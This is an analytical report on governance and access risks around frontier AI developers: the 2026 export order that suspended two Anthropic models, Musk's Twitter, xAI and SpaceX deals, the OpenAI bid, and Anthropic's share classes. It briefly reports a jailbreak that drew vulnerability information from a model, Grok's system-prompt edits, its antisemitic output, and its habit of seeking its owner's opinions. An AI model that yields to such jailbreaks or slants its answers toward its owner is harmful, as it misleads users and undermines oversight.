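Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Amazon's researchers then reportedly found a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) in which rephrasing a question got Fable 5 to reveal information about software vulnerabilities. They reportedly took this to the White House, though some reports say Amazon told Anthropic first. Roytburg quotes analysts who suspect a commercial motive, since Amazon invests in Anthropic but also sells competing models. Amazon may simply have been alarmed.

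On June 12 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the letter, which justified the order by citing a concern over "emerging and foundational technologies" on which US national security depends. The phrase comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of such technologies. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The order therefore covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

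The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company therefore suspended both models for all users. Americans also lost access, although the order still allowed them to use the models.

Anthropic called the flaw minor and said that competing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would reveal the same information without a jailbreak. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model that can write secure code. One signatory, Chris Wysopal of the software security company Veracode, said that removing the models hurt defenders as well as attackers, because companies use them to find flaws in their own code. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says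 Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Wysopal also complained that the government was not assessing the danger openly, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge who was right.

After two weeks the government let a limited group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. In exchange, Anthropic added safeguards and classifiers against jailbreaks, according to CyberScoop. Fable 5 would now hand over some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026).

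### How the shutdown differed from an outage

Cloud services fail fairly often for technical reasons, and many businesses prepare for this. Such preparations would have been of little use in June.

| | Ordinary technical outage | June directive |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Usually minutes or hours | 19 days |
| Warning | Usually none | None |
| Who can restore service | The supplier's engineers | The government, after negotiation |
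| Use of another host | Often works | Did not work |
| Use of another model | Works | Works |

A 99.9% availability commitment allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The June shutdown lasted more than 600 times as long. Technical failures and shutdowns like this one usually come without warning, but customers can expect engineers to fix a technical failure as fast as they can. In June nobody could say whether the models would be back in two days or six months. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted by Roytburg, expected an agreement within 48 hours, but it took 18 days.

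The directive applied to the model itself, so every host lost it. Buying the model through two cloud companies, which protects a customer when one of them fails, therefore didn't help. Cloud customers also waited longer to get the model back. According to GovCon Wire, Fable 5 was available on Anthropic's own platforms on July 1, while work to restore it on Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry was still under way.

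Customers have few legal remedies in such a case, because contracts commonly excuse a supplier that stops service when the law requires it. Customers also had no part in the talks between Anthropic and the government. Anthropic had sued over the Pentagon's label, but this time it negotiated. A lawsuit would have been harder because the 2018 export law exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules for challenging agencies in court.

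The two episodes also show that whether customers can be cut off depends on where the model runs. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but the company could not shut off copies installed on military systems. Ordinary customers reach the model over the internet, and in June a government order ended their access within hours.

### Businesses, allies and open models

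There is little evidence of serious losses to businesses in June. Few companies can have built Fable 5 into important products, because it had been on sale for only three days, and the directive did not cover Anthropic's older models. An order covering every version of Claude, or one issued a year after release, would have disrupted customers much more. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A multinational company with such controls might be able to keep a model for its American staff, but it would have to maintain two versions of the same workflow.

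Allied governments had more reason to worry, because the order treated their citizens like everyone else outside the United States. RUSI concludes that the US government can cut allied users off from a frontier model overnight. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in France that month but did not discuss the directive, according to RUSI. After a meeting there, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, but the Pentagon kept its label. RUSI also notes that Trump and other officials favour government stakes in AI companies, which could give Washington influence over a developer even without a controlling stake.

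The European Commission had just announced a package to develop AI tools and computing infrastructure in Europe, and a group of British companies including BAE Systems was planning a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Plans of this size take more than a few days to prepare, so the directive did not cause them, although it strengthened the case for them.

Other countries may turn to models whose weights anyone can download, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, just as nobody could recall the old versions of Stable Diffusion, so a government running its own copy would not have lost it on June 12. However, the best open models are less capable than those at the frontier, and the publisher can still withhold the next version.

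## A platform and a developer that changed hands: Twitter, xAI and SpaceX

A new owner, like a government, can cut off access. Elon Musk bought the social network Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following July. X later became part of his AI company, xAI, which then became part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Researchers and AI developers had long used Twitter's posts as data. Regulators and securities filings have since documented what happened to the platform unusually well.

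### Four transactions and who could object

In April 2022, Musk offered $54.20 a share for Twitter, or about $44 billion. Twitter's board adopted a plan to dilute his stake if it passed 15%, but accepted the offer ten days later. When Musk tried to withdraw in July, Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase, and its shareholders approved the sale in September. The board and shareholders could have refused the offer, but they wanted the price he had offered.

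| Date | Transaction | Value | Who could have refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Musk buys Twitter | About $44 billion | Twitter's board and shareholders |
| March 28, 2025 | xAI buys X | $33 billion | Musk, who controlled both companies |
| February 2, 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI, including X | $250 billion | Musk, who controlled both companies |
| June 12, 2026 | SpaceX's shares begin trading | $1.78 trillion for all of SpaceX | Investors could only decline to buy shares |

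The price for X comes from Fortune (2026), and the price for xAI from Dawn's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*. SpaceX's prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes both mergers as transactions between "entities under common control". Minority investors could complain about the terms, such as the 0.1433 SpaceX shares offered for each xAI share, but they probably couldn't have blocked either merger. Competition authorities look mainly for a loss of competition, and a social network, an AI developer and a rocket company hardly compete with one another.

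The listing raised about $86 billion, according to RBC Capital Markets' *Space, the final frontier, repriced* (2026), and PitchBook (2026) gives the valuation. The listing brought in many new owners but gave them little voting power. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Musk had 85.1% of the votes beforehand. SpaceX expected him to keep about 82% afterwards with only 46% of the shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each.

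About a fifth of all the votes come from shares that Musk can already vote but hasn't yet earned. He earns a billion of them only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. Removing him as chief executive or chairman would require a majority of the ten-vote shares, and he holds about 92% of those. Outsiders did gain information from the listing, including the terms on which SpaceX supplies Anthropic.

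### Fewer safety staff and slower responses

In June 2023 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, legally required X to disclose its staffing before and after Musk's purchase. eSafety published the answers in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024).

| Staff worldwide | October 27, 2022 | May 31, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
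| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

The total number of moderators fell by only 13%. The company made its deepest cuts among engineers, whose work typically includes building the tools that detect abuse. A platform can run its existing tools for a while without those engineers, so some of the damage may have come after the period these figures cover.

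The median time to respond to a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 to 12 hours for public posts and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages. The delay for direct messages matters more because X had no automated tool for finding hateful ones and relied entirely on users' reports. Staff cuts may not be the only cause, since the number of reports per day also rose by about 23% between the two periods that eSafety compared. The share of reports that X upheld changed little, from 0.86% before the purchase to 0.75% afterwards.

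When Musk took over Twitter, he promised that a council with diverse views would meet before the company reinstated any banned accounts, but nobody outside the company could hold him to this. Four weeks later Twitter announced that it had begun reinstating them. In December it disbanded its existing council of outside safety advisers and did not replace it. X told eSafety that it had reinstated 6,103 accounts, apparently in Australia alone, of which 194 had been suspended for hateful conduct. It said it had assessed the risk of each but had not watched them more closely afterwards.

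X contested a separate notice about child abuse material that eSafety had sent to Twitter in early 2023. It argued that the duty to answer had ended when Twitter merged into a new company, X Corp. An Australian appeal court held that X Corp. still had to respond, according to eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice*.

Antisemitic posts in English rose from 6,204 to 12,762 per week after the purchase, according to a count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, that eSafety cites. X replied to such criticism that it limits how many people see hateful posts, and that the posts it labels reach 81% fewer people. That helps X's readers, but a developer collecting posts as training data may still take in the ones that few people saw.

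### Who may use X's posts

Before the purchase, approved academics could download up to 10 million posts a month for free. In February 2023, Twitter announced that it would end free access. The cheapest package for large-scale use reportedly cost $42,000 a month. A $100 package allowed 10,000 posts a month, a thousandth of the old academic limit. X has since introduced pay-per-use pricing, which deducts credits for each request.

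European law requires large platforms to give researchers some access to data. Under X's developer agreement (X, 2025), researchers may use this access only to study systemic risks in the European Union, and may share the data outside their approved group only with regulators or where the law requires it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

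AI developers lost access later. X loosened its rules on outside use of its data in October 2024, according to iAfrica. On June 4, 2025, ten weeks after xAI bought it, X changed its developer agreement to ban all users of its data service from training or fine-tuning a foundation or frontier model on its posts. The ban also applies to universities that want to train open models. Vidonne (2025) suggests in *X ban using its content or API* that X wanted to reserve the posts for its own models or sell exclusive access.

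xAI kept its own access. SpaceX tells investors that Grok, xAI's model, has "proprietary access" to about 350 million posts a day and calls this an advantage over competitors. The merger didn't create that access, because Grok had drawn on X's posts since its launch in November 2023, when X and xAI were separate companies. But until June 2025 other developers could hope to buy similar data. Afterwards they needed an exception from a company that a competitor owned.

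### Grok's failures and xAI's explanations

Developers steer a model partly through a system prompt, instructions that it receives before each conversation. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change the model's answers within minutes, without retraining the model.

In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and xAI reversed it. On May 14 Grok's answers to unrelated questions began to include claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often posted about. xAI again blamed an unauthorised edit. It promised to publish its prompts, monitor Grok around the clock and stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

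On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks on X. This time xAI blamed a software update that had been live for 16 hours. It said the update had restored old instructions, including one not to fear offending people, and that these made Grok imitate the posts it was replying to, even extremist ones. If xAI's account is right, the model's weights were unchanged, and filtering its training data would not have prevented the incident, because the problem came from the instructions and the posts Grok read while answering.

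Days later, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for those of xAI or Musk. The company changed the prompt to discourage this. If the explanation is right, an owner's views can influence a model's answers without anyone ordering it.

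Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images. X first restricted image generation on the platform to paying users, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. It also warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. SpaceX reports investigations in several countries and lawsuits over such images. In February, the Irish data protection regulator opened an inquiry into Grok's use of Europeans' personal data, including children's.

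SpaceX acknowledges in its prospectus that features such as a "Spicy" image mode carry a higher risk of explicit and non-consensual images. The company chose to offer these features, so the risk came partly from a product decision and not only from users.

No published evidence shows that Musk ordered the edits of February or May. There is stronger evidence that xAI's internal checks were weak, because a second unauthorised edit came less than three months after the first, and the July failure came eight weeks after xAI had promised better controls. Musk has influenced Grok openly, however. In June 2025, after complaining about its answers, he said xAI would use a new version to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on the result.

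### How much the changes of ownership explain

The cuts to safety staff, the end of free data and the training ban all came within months after a transfer of ownership. The Grok episodes don't fit that pattern, because Musk founded xAI and controlled it throughout. The first episode came before xAI bought X, and the sexualised images came before SpaceX bought xAI. xAI's dismissal of its tutors in September 2025 didn't follow a change of control either. Grok's record is therefore evidence about a developer with one dominant owner, and provides little evidence of what a new owner would do.

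Even in Twitter's case, we can't observe what the company would have done if Musk hadn't bought it. Meta, which kept the same controlling owner, cut about a quarter of its workforce in two rounds that winter. Reddit began charging for large-scale data access in 2023, and many websites started barring AI crawlers the same year. Twitter might have made some of the same changes under its old owners. Musk's purchase also left the company with about $13 billion of debt, and an owner without that debt might have had less reason to cut costs and raise prices.

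An 80% cut in safety engineers within seven months is hard to attribute to an industry trend, though the charge for data is easier to explain that way. The evidence on the training ban is mixed, because other platforms were imposing similar restrictions but X had been moving in the opposite direction until xAI bought it. The staffing figures come from X, which did not fully comply with eSafety's demand for information, according to eSafety.

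### Computing power for a competitor

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic in its two Colossus data-centre clusters, where SpaceX also trains Grok. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) calculated its headline total from those terms, but the guaranteed amount is much smaller.

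In the first public prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, either company could cancel the deal on 90 days' notice. The amended version of June 3 adds that this right begins after an initial three months. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Musk described the deal as "a 180 day lease" followed by 90 days' notice.

If the new wording means neither company can give notice during the first three months, the contract would last roughly six months or more. That would guarantee SpaceX between $5 billion and $7.5 billion (four months at the full price and two at the reduced fee), at most a sixth of the headline figure. Cape Fear Advisors assumes either company could give notice from the start and estimates the commitment at about $3.8 billion.

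Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term "as I thought we might need the compute back at some point" (quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*). The prospectus also says SpaceX can take back capacity for its own projects if needed. It says SpaceX has enough capacity for both Grok and Anthropic, but that could change as Grok grows.

Ninety days is very little time to replace this much computing power. SpaceX says a 100-megawatt data centre on a new site typically takes two years to build, and its own quickest cluster build took 91 days in an existing building. Anthropic has ordered other capacity, but the first gigawatt from AMD, roughly as much as both Colossus clusters provided in early 2026, is not due until the first half of 2027. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the SpaceX capacity mainly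 runs Claude for subscribers, so a sudden withdrawal would probably affect them first.

Cancelling would also cost SpaceX a contract worth about $15 billion a year, nearly five times what its AI business took in during 2025 and 80% of the whole company's revenue that year. However, SpaceX has found another large customer in Google, which agreed in June to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips. That is roughly $8,400 per chip each month, compared with $3,800 for Anthropic. Google may be getting newer chips, but the price suggests that SpaceX could find other buyers for capacity it took back from Anthropic.

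Under the contract, Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data, so it has a legal claim if SpaceX misuses them. But running Claude on Colossus requires loading the weights onto a competitor's machines. Musk has shown a wider interest in controlling frontier developers, having led a bid for OpenAI in 2025.

SpaceX may also come to own one of Anthropic's customers. In April 2026 it obtained an option to buy Cursor, whose code editor offers Claude, for shares worth $60 billion. If SpaceX ended the option agreement, it would owe Cursor $10 billion in fees. SpaceX expects data from Cursor's users to improve Grok. In 2025 Anthropic stopped supplying Claude to Windsurf because it expected OpenAI to buy the company. If Anthropic did the same to Cursor under SpaceX's ownership, SpaceX could respond by giving notice to end Anthropic's access to the SpaceX chips that run Claude.

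## A hostile purchase of a frontier developer: the bid for OpenAI and later defences

A year before Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, he tried to buy OpenAI, a much larger AI company. On February 10, 2025, his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, sent OpenAI's board a $97.4 billion offer from an investor group led by Musk. The board unanimously refused it four days later. OpenAI has since changed its structure, and Anthropic has listed on the stock market with more elaborate defences against a hostile buyer.

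### What Musk offered to buy

*Altman says ‘no thank you’ to reported Musk bid for OpenAI* (Clark and Metz, 2025) describes an offer for the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, while Capacity's *Musk’s $97.4bn bid to buy OpenAI falls short* describes an offer for all of the company's assets. The price fits the first description better. Investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, so $97.4 billion was low for the whole business but could have been a good price for the charity's interest in it. Toberoff said the group would match or exceed any other offer.

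The non-profit's control made the bid possible. Outside investors had rights to a share of the profits, but the non-profit's directors ran the business, so a buyer could approach one organisation instead of collecting shares from many. The non-profit was also planning to give up its control in exchange for shares. In December 2024 OpenAI had proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. An outsider could therefore ask why the non-profit's directors would not accept cash instead.

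The non-profit's control also let the directors refuse. Twitter's board gave way to Musk in 2022 because its shareholders wanted the price he offered. OpenAI's directors owed their duty to its mission. Because the charity had no shareholders and its directors chose their own successors, a disappointed bidder could not ask investors to vote them out. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, wrote that the proposal "is not in the best interests of OAI's mission", according to Arab News' *OpenAI board unanimously rejects Elon Musk’s $97.4 billion proposal* (2025). The chairman, Bret Taylor, called it an attempt by Musk to disrupt his competition. OpenAI also said that any future bid would be disingenuous, according to Reuters' *OpenAI board rejects Musk's $97.4 billion offer* (2025).

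### How the bid affected OpenAI's restructuring

A charity that gives up a valuable asset must receive fair value for it, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge OpenAI's terms. The bid gave them a price to compare those terms with. If the directors had later accepted shares worth $40 billion for the non-profit's control of the company, either attorney general could have asked why they had turned down $97.4 billion.

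The bid is good evidence of OpenAI's value only if Musk meant to pay. The board questioned whether it was genuine and pointed out that it was "subject to numerous conditions", according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Rejects Elon Musk’s $97.4 Billion Bid to Buy the Company*. Musk offered to withdraw it if OpenAI abandoned the conversion, which suggests that stopping the conversion mattered to him at least as much as owning the company. He had argued for some time that the conversion betrayed OpenAI's founding mission, though his own AI company was run for profit, as Semafor's *OpenAI board rejects Elon Musk’s takeover bid* (2025) notes.

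Musk was also suing OpenAI, and in March 2025 a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to halt the restructuring while the case continued. OpenAI then countersued, calling the bid a sham designed to disrupt its business, and in August the judge refused to dismiss that claim. Neither ruling decided whether the restructuring was lawful.

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the most disputed part of its plan and said the non-profit would keep control. It credited talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The bid may have strengthened the officials' position, but they had other reasons to object, so the bid's own effect is hard to judge.

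OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) explains that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the new public benefit corporation and appoints all its directors. At the $500 billion valuation of the time, that stake was worth about $130 billion, a third more than Musk's group had offered, and the foundation kept control. Delaware's attorney general also required the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. A foundation committee can stop the release of a model.

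Someone who bought the other 74% of OpenAI would therefore not gain the right to appoint any directors. The weak point is the agreement with the attorneys general, which the parties can amend. If the structure makes it hard for OpenAI to go public at a good price, a commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked for changes.

### What a buyer would control on the first day

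If a hostile party managed to buy a frontier developer, it could act as soon as the purchase closed, through the directors and managers it appointed.

| What the buyer would control | What it could do at once | What might restrain it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copy them to its own computers, retrain them or publish them | Export controls, if the weights went abroad |
| Unreleased models | Use versions that the developer thought too risky to sell | Some reporting duties, but few limits on internal use |
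| Users' data | Read stored conversations and train on them | Privacy law and the developer's earlier promises to users |
| Security | Decide who can reach the weights and replace anyone who objects | Laws that protect whistleblowers |
| Release decisions | Switch off classifiers or serve customers the developer had refused | Criminal law, export controls and the rules of hosting companies |
| Voluntary safety policies | Rewrite or withdraw them | Duties to publish the changes |

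The weights matter most. Unlike a thief, an owner can get a copy by ordering the security staff to hand it over. Controls designed to stop one dishonest employee, such as requiring two people to approve any transfer, don't help if the new management appoints both of them. If the new owner published the weights, a court could later cancel the purchase and restore the previous directors, but nobody could recall the copies.

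User data has more legal protection. A company is usually still bound by the privacy terms under which it collected data, and US regulators can treat a broken privacy promise as deception. But privacy policies commonly let a company pass its records to a buyer, and regulators would probably act only after someone had read those records.

### What might not come with the company

The staff are the part of a developer that a buyer is least certain to keep. OpenAI's directors faced this risk in 2023, when nearly all of its employees threatened to leave. The computing contracts are almost as uncertain. Commercial contracts often let a supplier cancel after a change of control, and some let it cancel without one. For example, either company can cancel SpaceX's deal with Anthropic on 90 days' notice.

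Some of Anthropic's financing depends on results. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, examined the contracts that Anthropic published with its prospectus. Google tied its financing to revenue targets, and Amazon tied its own to computing capacity. The chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of chip rent in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic is in breach. Interest is added to the debt each quarter, so at the higher rate $42 billion would grow to about $47.7 billion in a year. A buyer who drove customers away could both lose financing and face larger debts.

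Licences and government permissions may not transfer either. A rights holder can license a dataset to one named company and forbid transfer to another. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance depends partly on who owns the company. A foreign buyer would face government review of the purchase.

A buyer would also be bound by rights that partners already hold. Under its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft has the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. A new owner of OpenAI would get the weights but could not stop Microsoft from using them.

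These obstacles reduce the value of the business more than they reduce the danger. A buyer that only wanted to run or publish the current model would need few staff, few chips and little money. The current weights lose commercial value as competitors catch up, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so.

### Whether safety policies and SB 53 bind a new owner

Frontier developers publish policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what precautions they will take. These are company documents, not contracts with the public, so directors appointed by a new owner could amend them.

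California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives such policies some legal weight. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, describe how they protect unreleased weights, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They must not make false statements about whether they are following the framework.

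These duties belong to the developer, so they would continue if someone bought the company. But the new owner could make a material change to the framework as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A hostile owner would have to tell the public that it had weakened its precautions, possibly weeks after doing so, but the law would not give anyone a veto.

Its penalties are also small for a company of this size. A violation costs at most $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The maximum penalty equals about eight minutes of that revenue.

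A buyer might also try to avoid SB 53 by purchasing only the weights, not the company. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A buyer that retrained the weights might meet that definition, but one that ran them unchanged could argue that it had not trained a model.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Neither the safety policies nor SB 53 would stop a hostile owner from changing course, so the main protection is to keep such an owner from gaining control. Before it listed, Anthropic designed its shares to prevent this.

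Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and amended it several times. The summary of control in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) is almost identical to the original. That amendment, dated November 17, offered 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, puts the resulting valuation at $1.5 trillion. Trading began on November 19, and the sale closed on November 20. It was the largest stock-market listing on record, ahead of SpaceX's in June, according to Revell (2026) in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

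The shares come in five classes, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
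| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote covers proposals put to shareholders and the election of three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four, though one of those seats requires an additional approval (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The 50.1% applies to the general vote and can't be added to the trust's four seats, so the founders can win every general vote without choosing most of the board.

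The trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic published the final prospectus. It cannot manage the company or set its strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Its influence comes from choosing directors, who oversee the managers.

### Buying shares in the market

In an ordinary company, a buyer with more than half the shares can replace the board. At Anthropic, a buyer with every Class A share would have 49.9% of the general vote and be outvoted by the founders, who hold the single Class F share. Issuing more shares wouldn't change this, because it can't dilute Class F. The 980 million shares sold in November were in any case only about 5% of the company.

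The largest outside holders could not sell control either. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6%, worth about $219 billion at the offer price, and Google's at 13.4%, worth about $201 billion. Their Class N shares become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. The new votes would count towards the same 49.9%, so they would dilute the votes of other Class A holders but not those of the founders.

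A merger would not get round this, because under Delaware law the directors normally have to approve it before shareholders vote. A buyer would need the approval of the trust's directors, or of at least one of them and the other three, and then the founders' share of the vote.

Suppliers have more influence through contracts than through shares. Anthropic has about $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing, and $70.7 billion of that falls due within a year of September 30. Suppliers' contracts set out when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't mean anyone has used them to pressure the company. The listing made such pressure less likely for now, because it left Anthropic with about $117 billion in new cash.

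Anthropic's special shares protect the founders and the trust from being outvoted, but if the company ran out of money, its creditors could demand changes that no shareholder could force.

### Buying out the founders

Anthropic's founders own little of the company compared with their voting power. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At $83 a share, each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion but makes up only 1.3% of the company. A buyer could purchase all the founders' Class A shares without acquiring the Class F share, which belongs to their joint company. The Class F share lets the founders sell or give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do, without losing control.

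A buyer would do better to persuade the founders to vote its way, which normally means winning over a majority of those who remain. It could also try to divide them. If no majority of the founders agrees, their Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A buyer with 55% of the Class A votes would then also receive 55% of the founders' votes, and so 55% of the total. A disagreement among the seven founders could therefore give a majority to a buyer they could otherwise outvote.

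Persuading founders to leave would work more slowly. Class F disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the joint company, so at least five would have to go. After that, the Class A holders would decide general votes. But the board would then divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies once commonly used staggered terms to slow down hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to wait for each group to come up for election. The trust would also still elect a majority of the board.

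### Overriding the trust

The trust's share matters more to a hostile buyer than the founders' share, because four directors can outvote three. Nobody can buy the trust's share on the market, and Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and can stay indefinitely. When one leaves, the others elect a replacement by majority vote.

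Before the listing, critics worried about a different route, because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust, according to Fortune. An investor could in principle have assembled enough votes, removed the trust, cut safety spending to raise profits and then sold its shares at a higher price. Outsiders couldn't judge how difficult this would be. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the company's charter in early October and found no way for shareholders to override the trust without its consent. It concluded that any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic published that agreement with its prospectus later that month.

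Insiders now hold the power to overrule Anthropic's trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can do this by acting together. Employees' votes probably come from their Class E shares, which they lose if they go to work for a competitor, so a rival can't hire hundreds of the company's engineers and use their votes against the trust.

This protects the trust from a hostile investor but not from the people it is supposed to oversee. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to get their way, whereas Anthropic's founders and employees can override the trust by voting together. A buyer that wanted to remove the trust would have the best chance if it won over both the founders and the employees, for example with a generous offer for their shares.

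A vacancy can also weaken the trust. According to loops, one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive break most ties. The trust had lacked its majority since May because it had not filled the seat.

That charter also required Anthropic to warn the trust before it transferred a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares, though a warning helps only if the trust's directors act on it. The warning about models is valuable because a buyer who wants only the weights might try to buy them separately.

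Anthropic has considered that someone who doesn't support its mission might obtain the trust's share. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance the required interests. This is a weak restraint on a hostile owner, because directors can weigh those interests in many ways. They could abandon a safety policy and argue that faster development served humanity better.

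### Seizing two shares that have no economic value

The US government can take property without the owner's consent, but the Constitution requires it to pay just compensation. Porcaro argues in Tech Policy Press that Anthropic's defences against private buyers might make a seizure by the state cheaper.

His argument starts with a company that has 100 million ordinary shares worth $2 each. A government would owe about $200 million if it seized them all, but only $102 million if it seized 51%, which would be enough to replace the board. It could save much more at Anthropic, where two shares, Classes T and F, together elect every director and decide every general vote but have no claim on profits. The government could take those two shares and leave the $1.5 trillion of ordinary stock with its owners.

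The price would probably not be zero, since control of Anthropic is clearly worth something, but Porcaro thinks it might be far below the value of the company. US courts have long measured compensation by what the owner lost, not what the government gained. That principle helps the government because the trust receives no income from its share. A court might instead look at the premium buyers pay for control. If that premium were 25% of the market price, control would be worth about $375 billion. The range is so wide that neither side could predict the result.

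The government would first have to show that it had the authority. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without approval from Congress. Anthropic's founders and trustees would almost certainly rely on that case. The government might answer that an existing law already gave it the power, or that the emergency was more serious than the one in 1952.

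Ordinary shareholders would sue as well. They would still own their shares, but the government might run the company in a way that made the shares worth much less. Porcaro expects their claim to be weak if the business carried on much as before and stronger if the government closed it. Anthropic also warned them in its prospectus that the trust might act against their financial interests, and a public benefit corporation never promises to maximise profits. Courts have little experience with such seizures, so Porcaro expects judges to be sceptical even if the basic reasoning is sound.

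Porcaro's argument gives good reason to think that the price of Anthropic's ordinary shares would not deter a government. It is less convincing as a prediction that a government would seize the company, because engineers could leave afterwards, as he acknowledges, and a government has easier ways to get much of what it wants. In 2026 the Commerce Department had two models withdrawn with a single letter, and the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. A government would need to seize the company only if it wanted to direct the research or take the weights.

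In that case the trust's share would be the better target, because it alone carries the right to elect a majority of the board. OpenAI has the same weakness, since a single foundation appoints all its directors.

### Protection from outsiders and power for insiders

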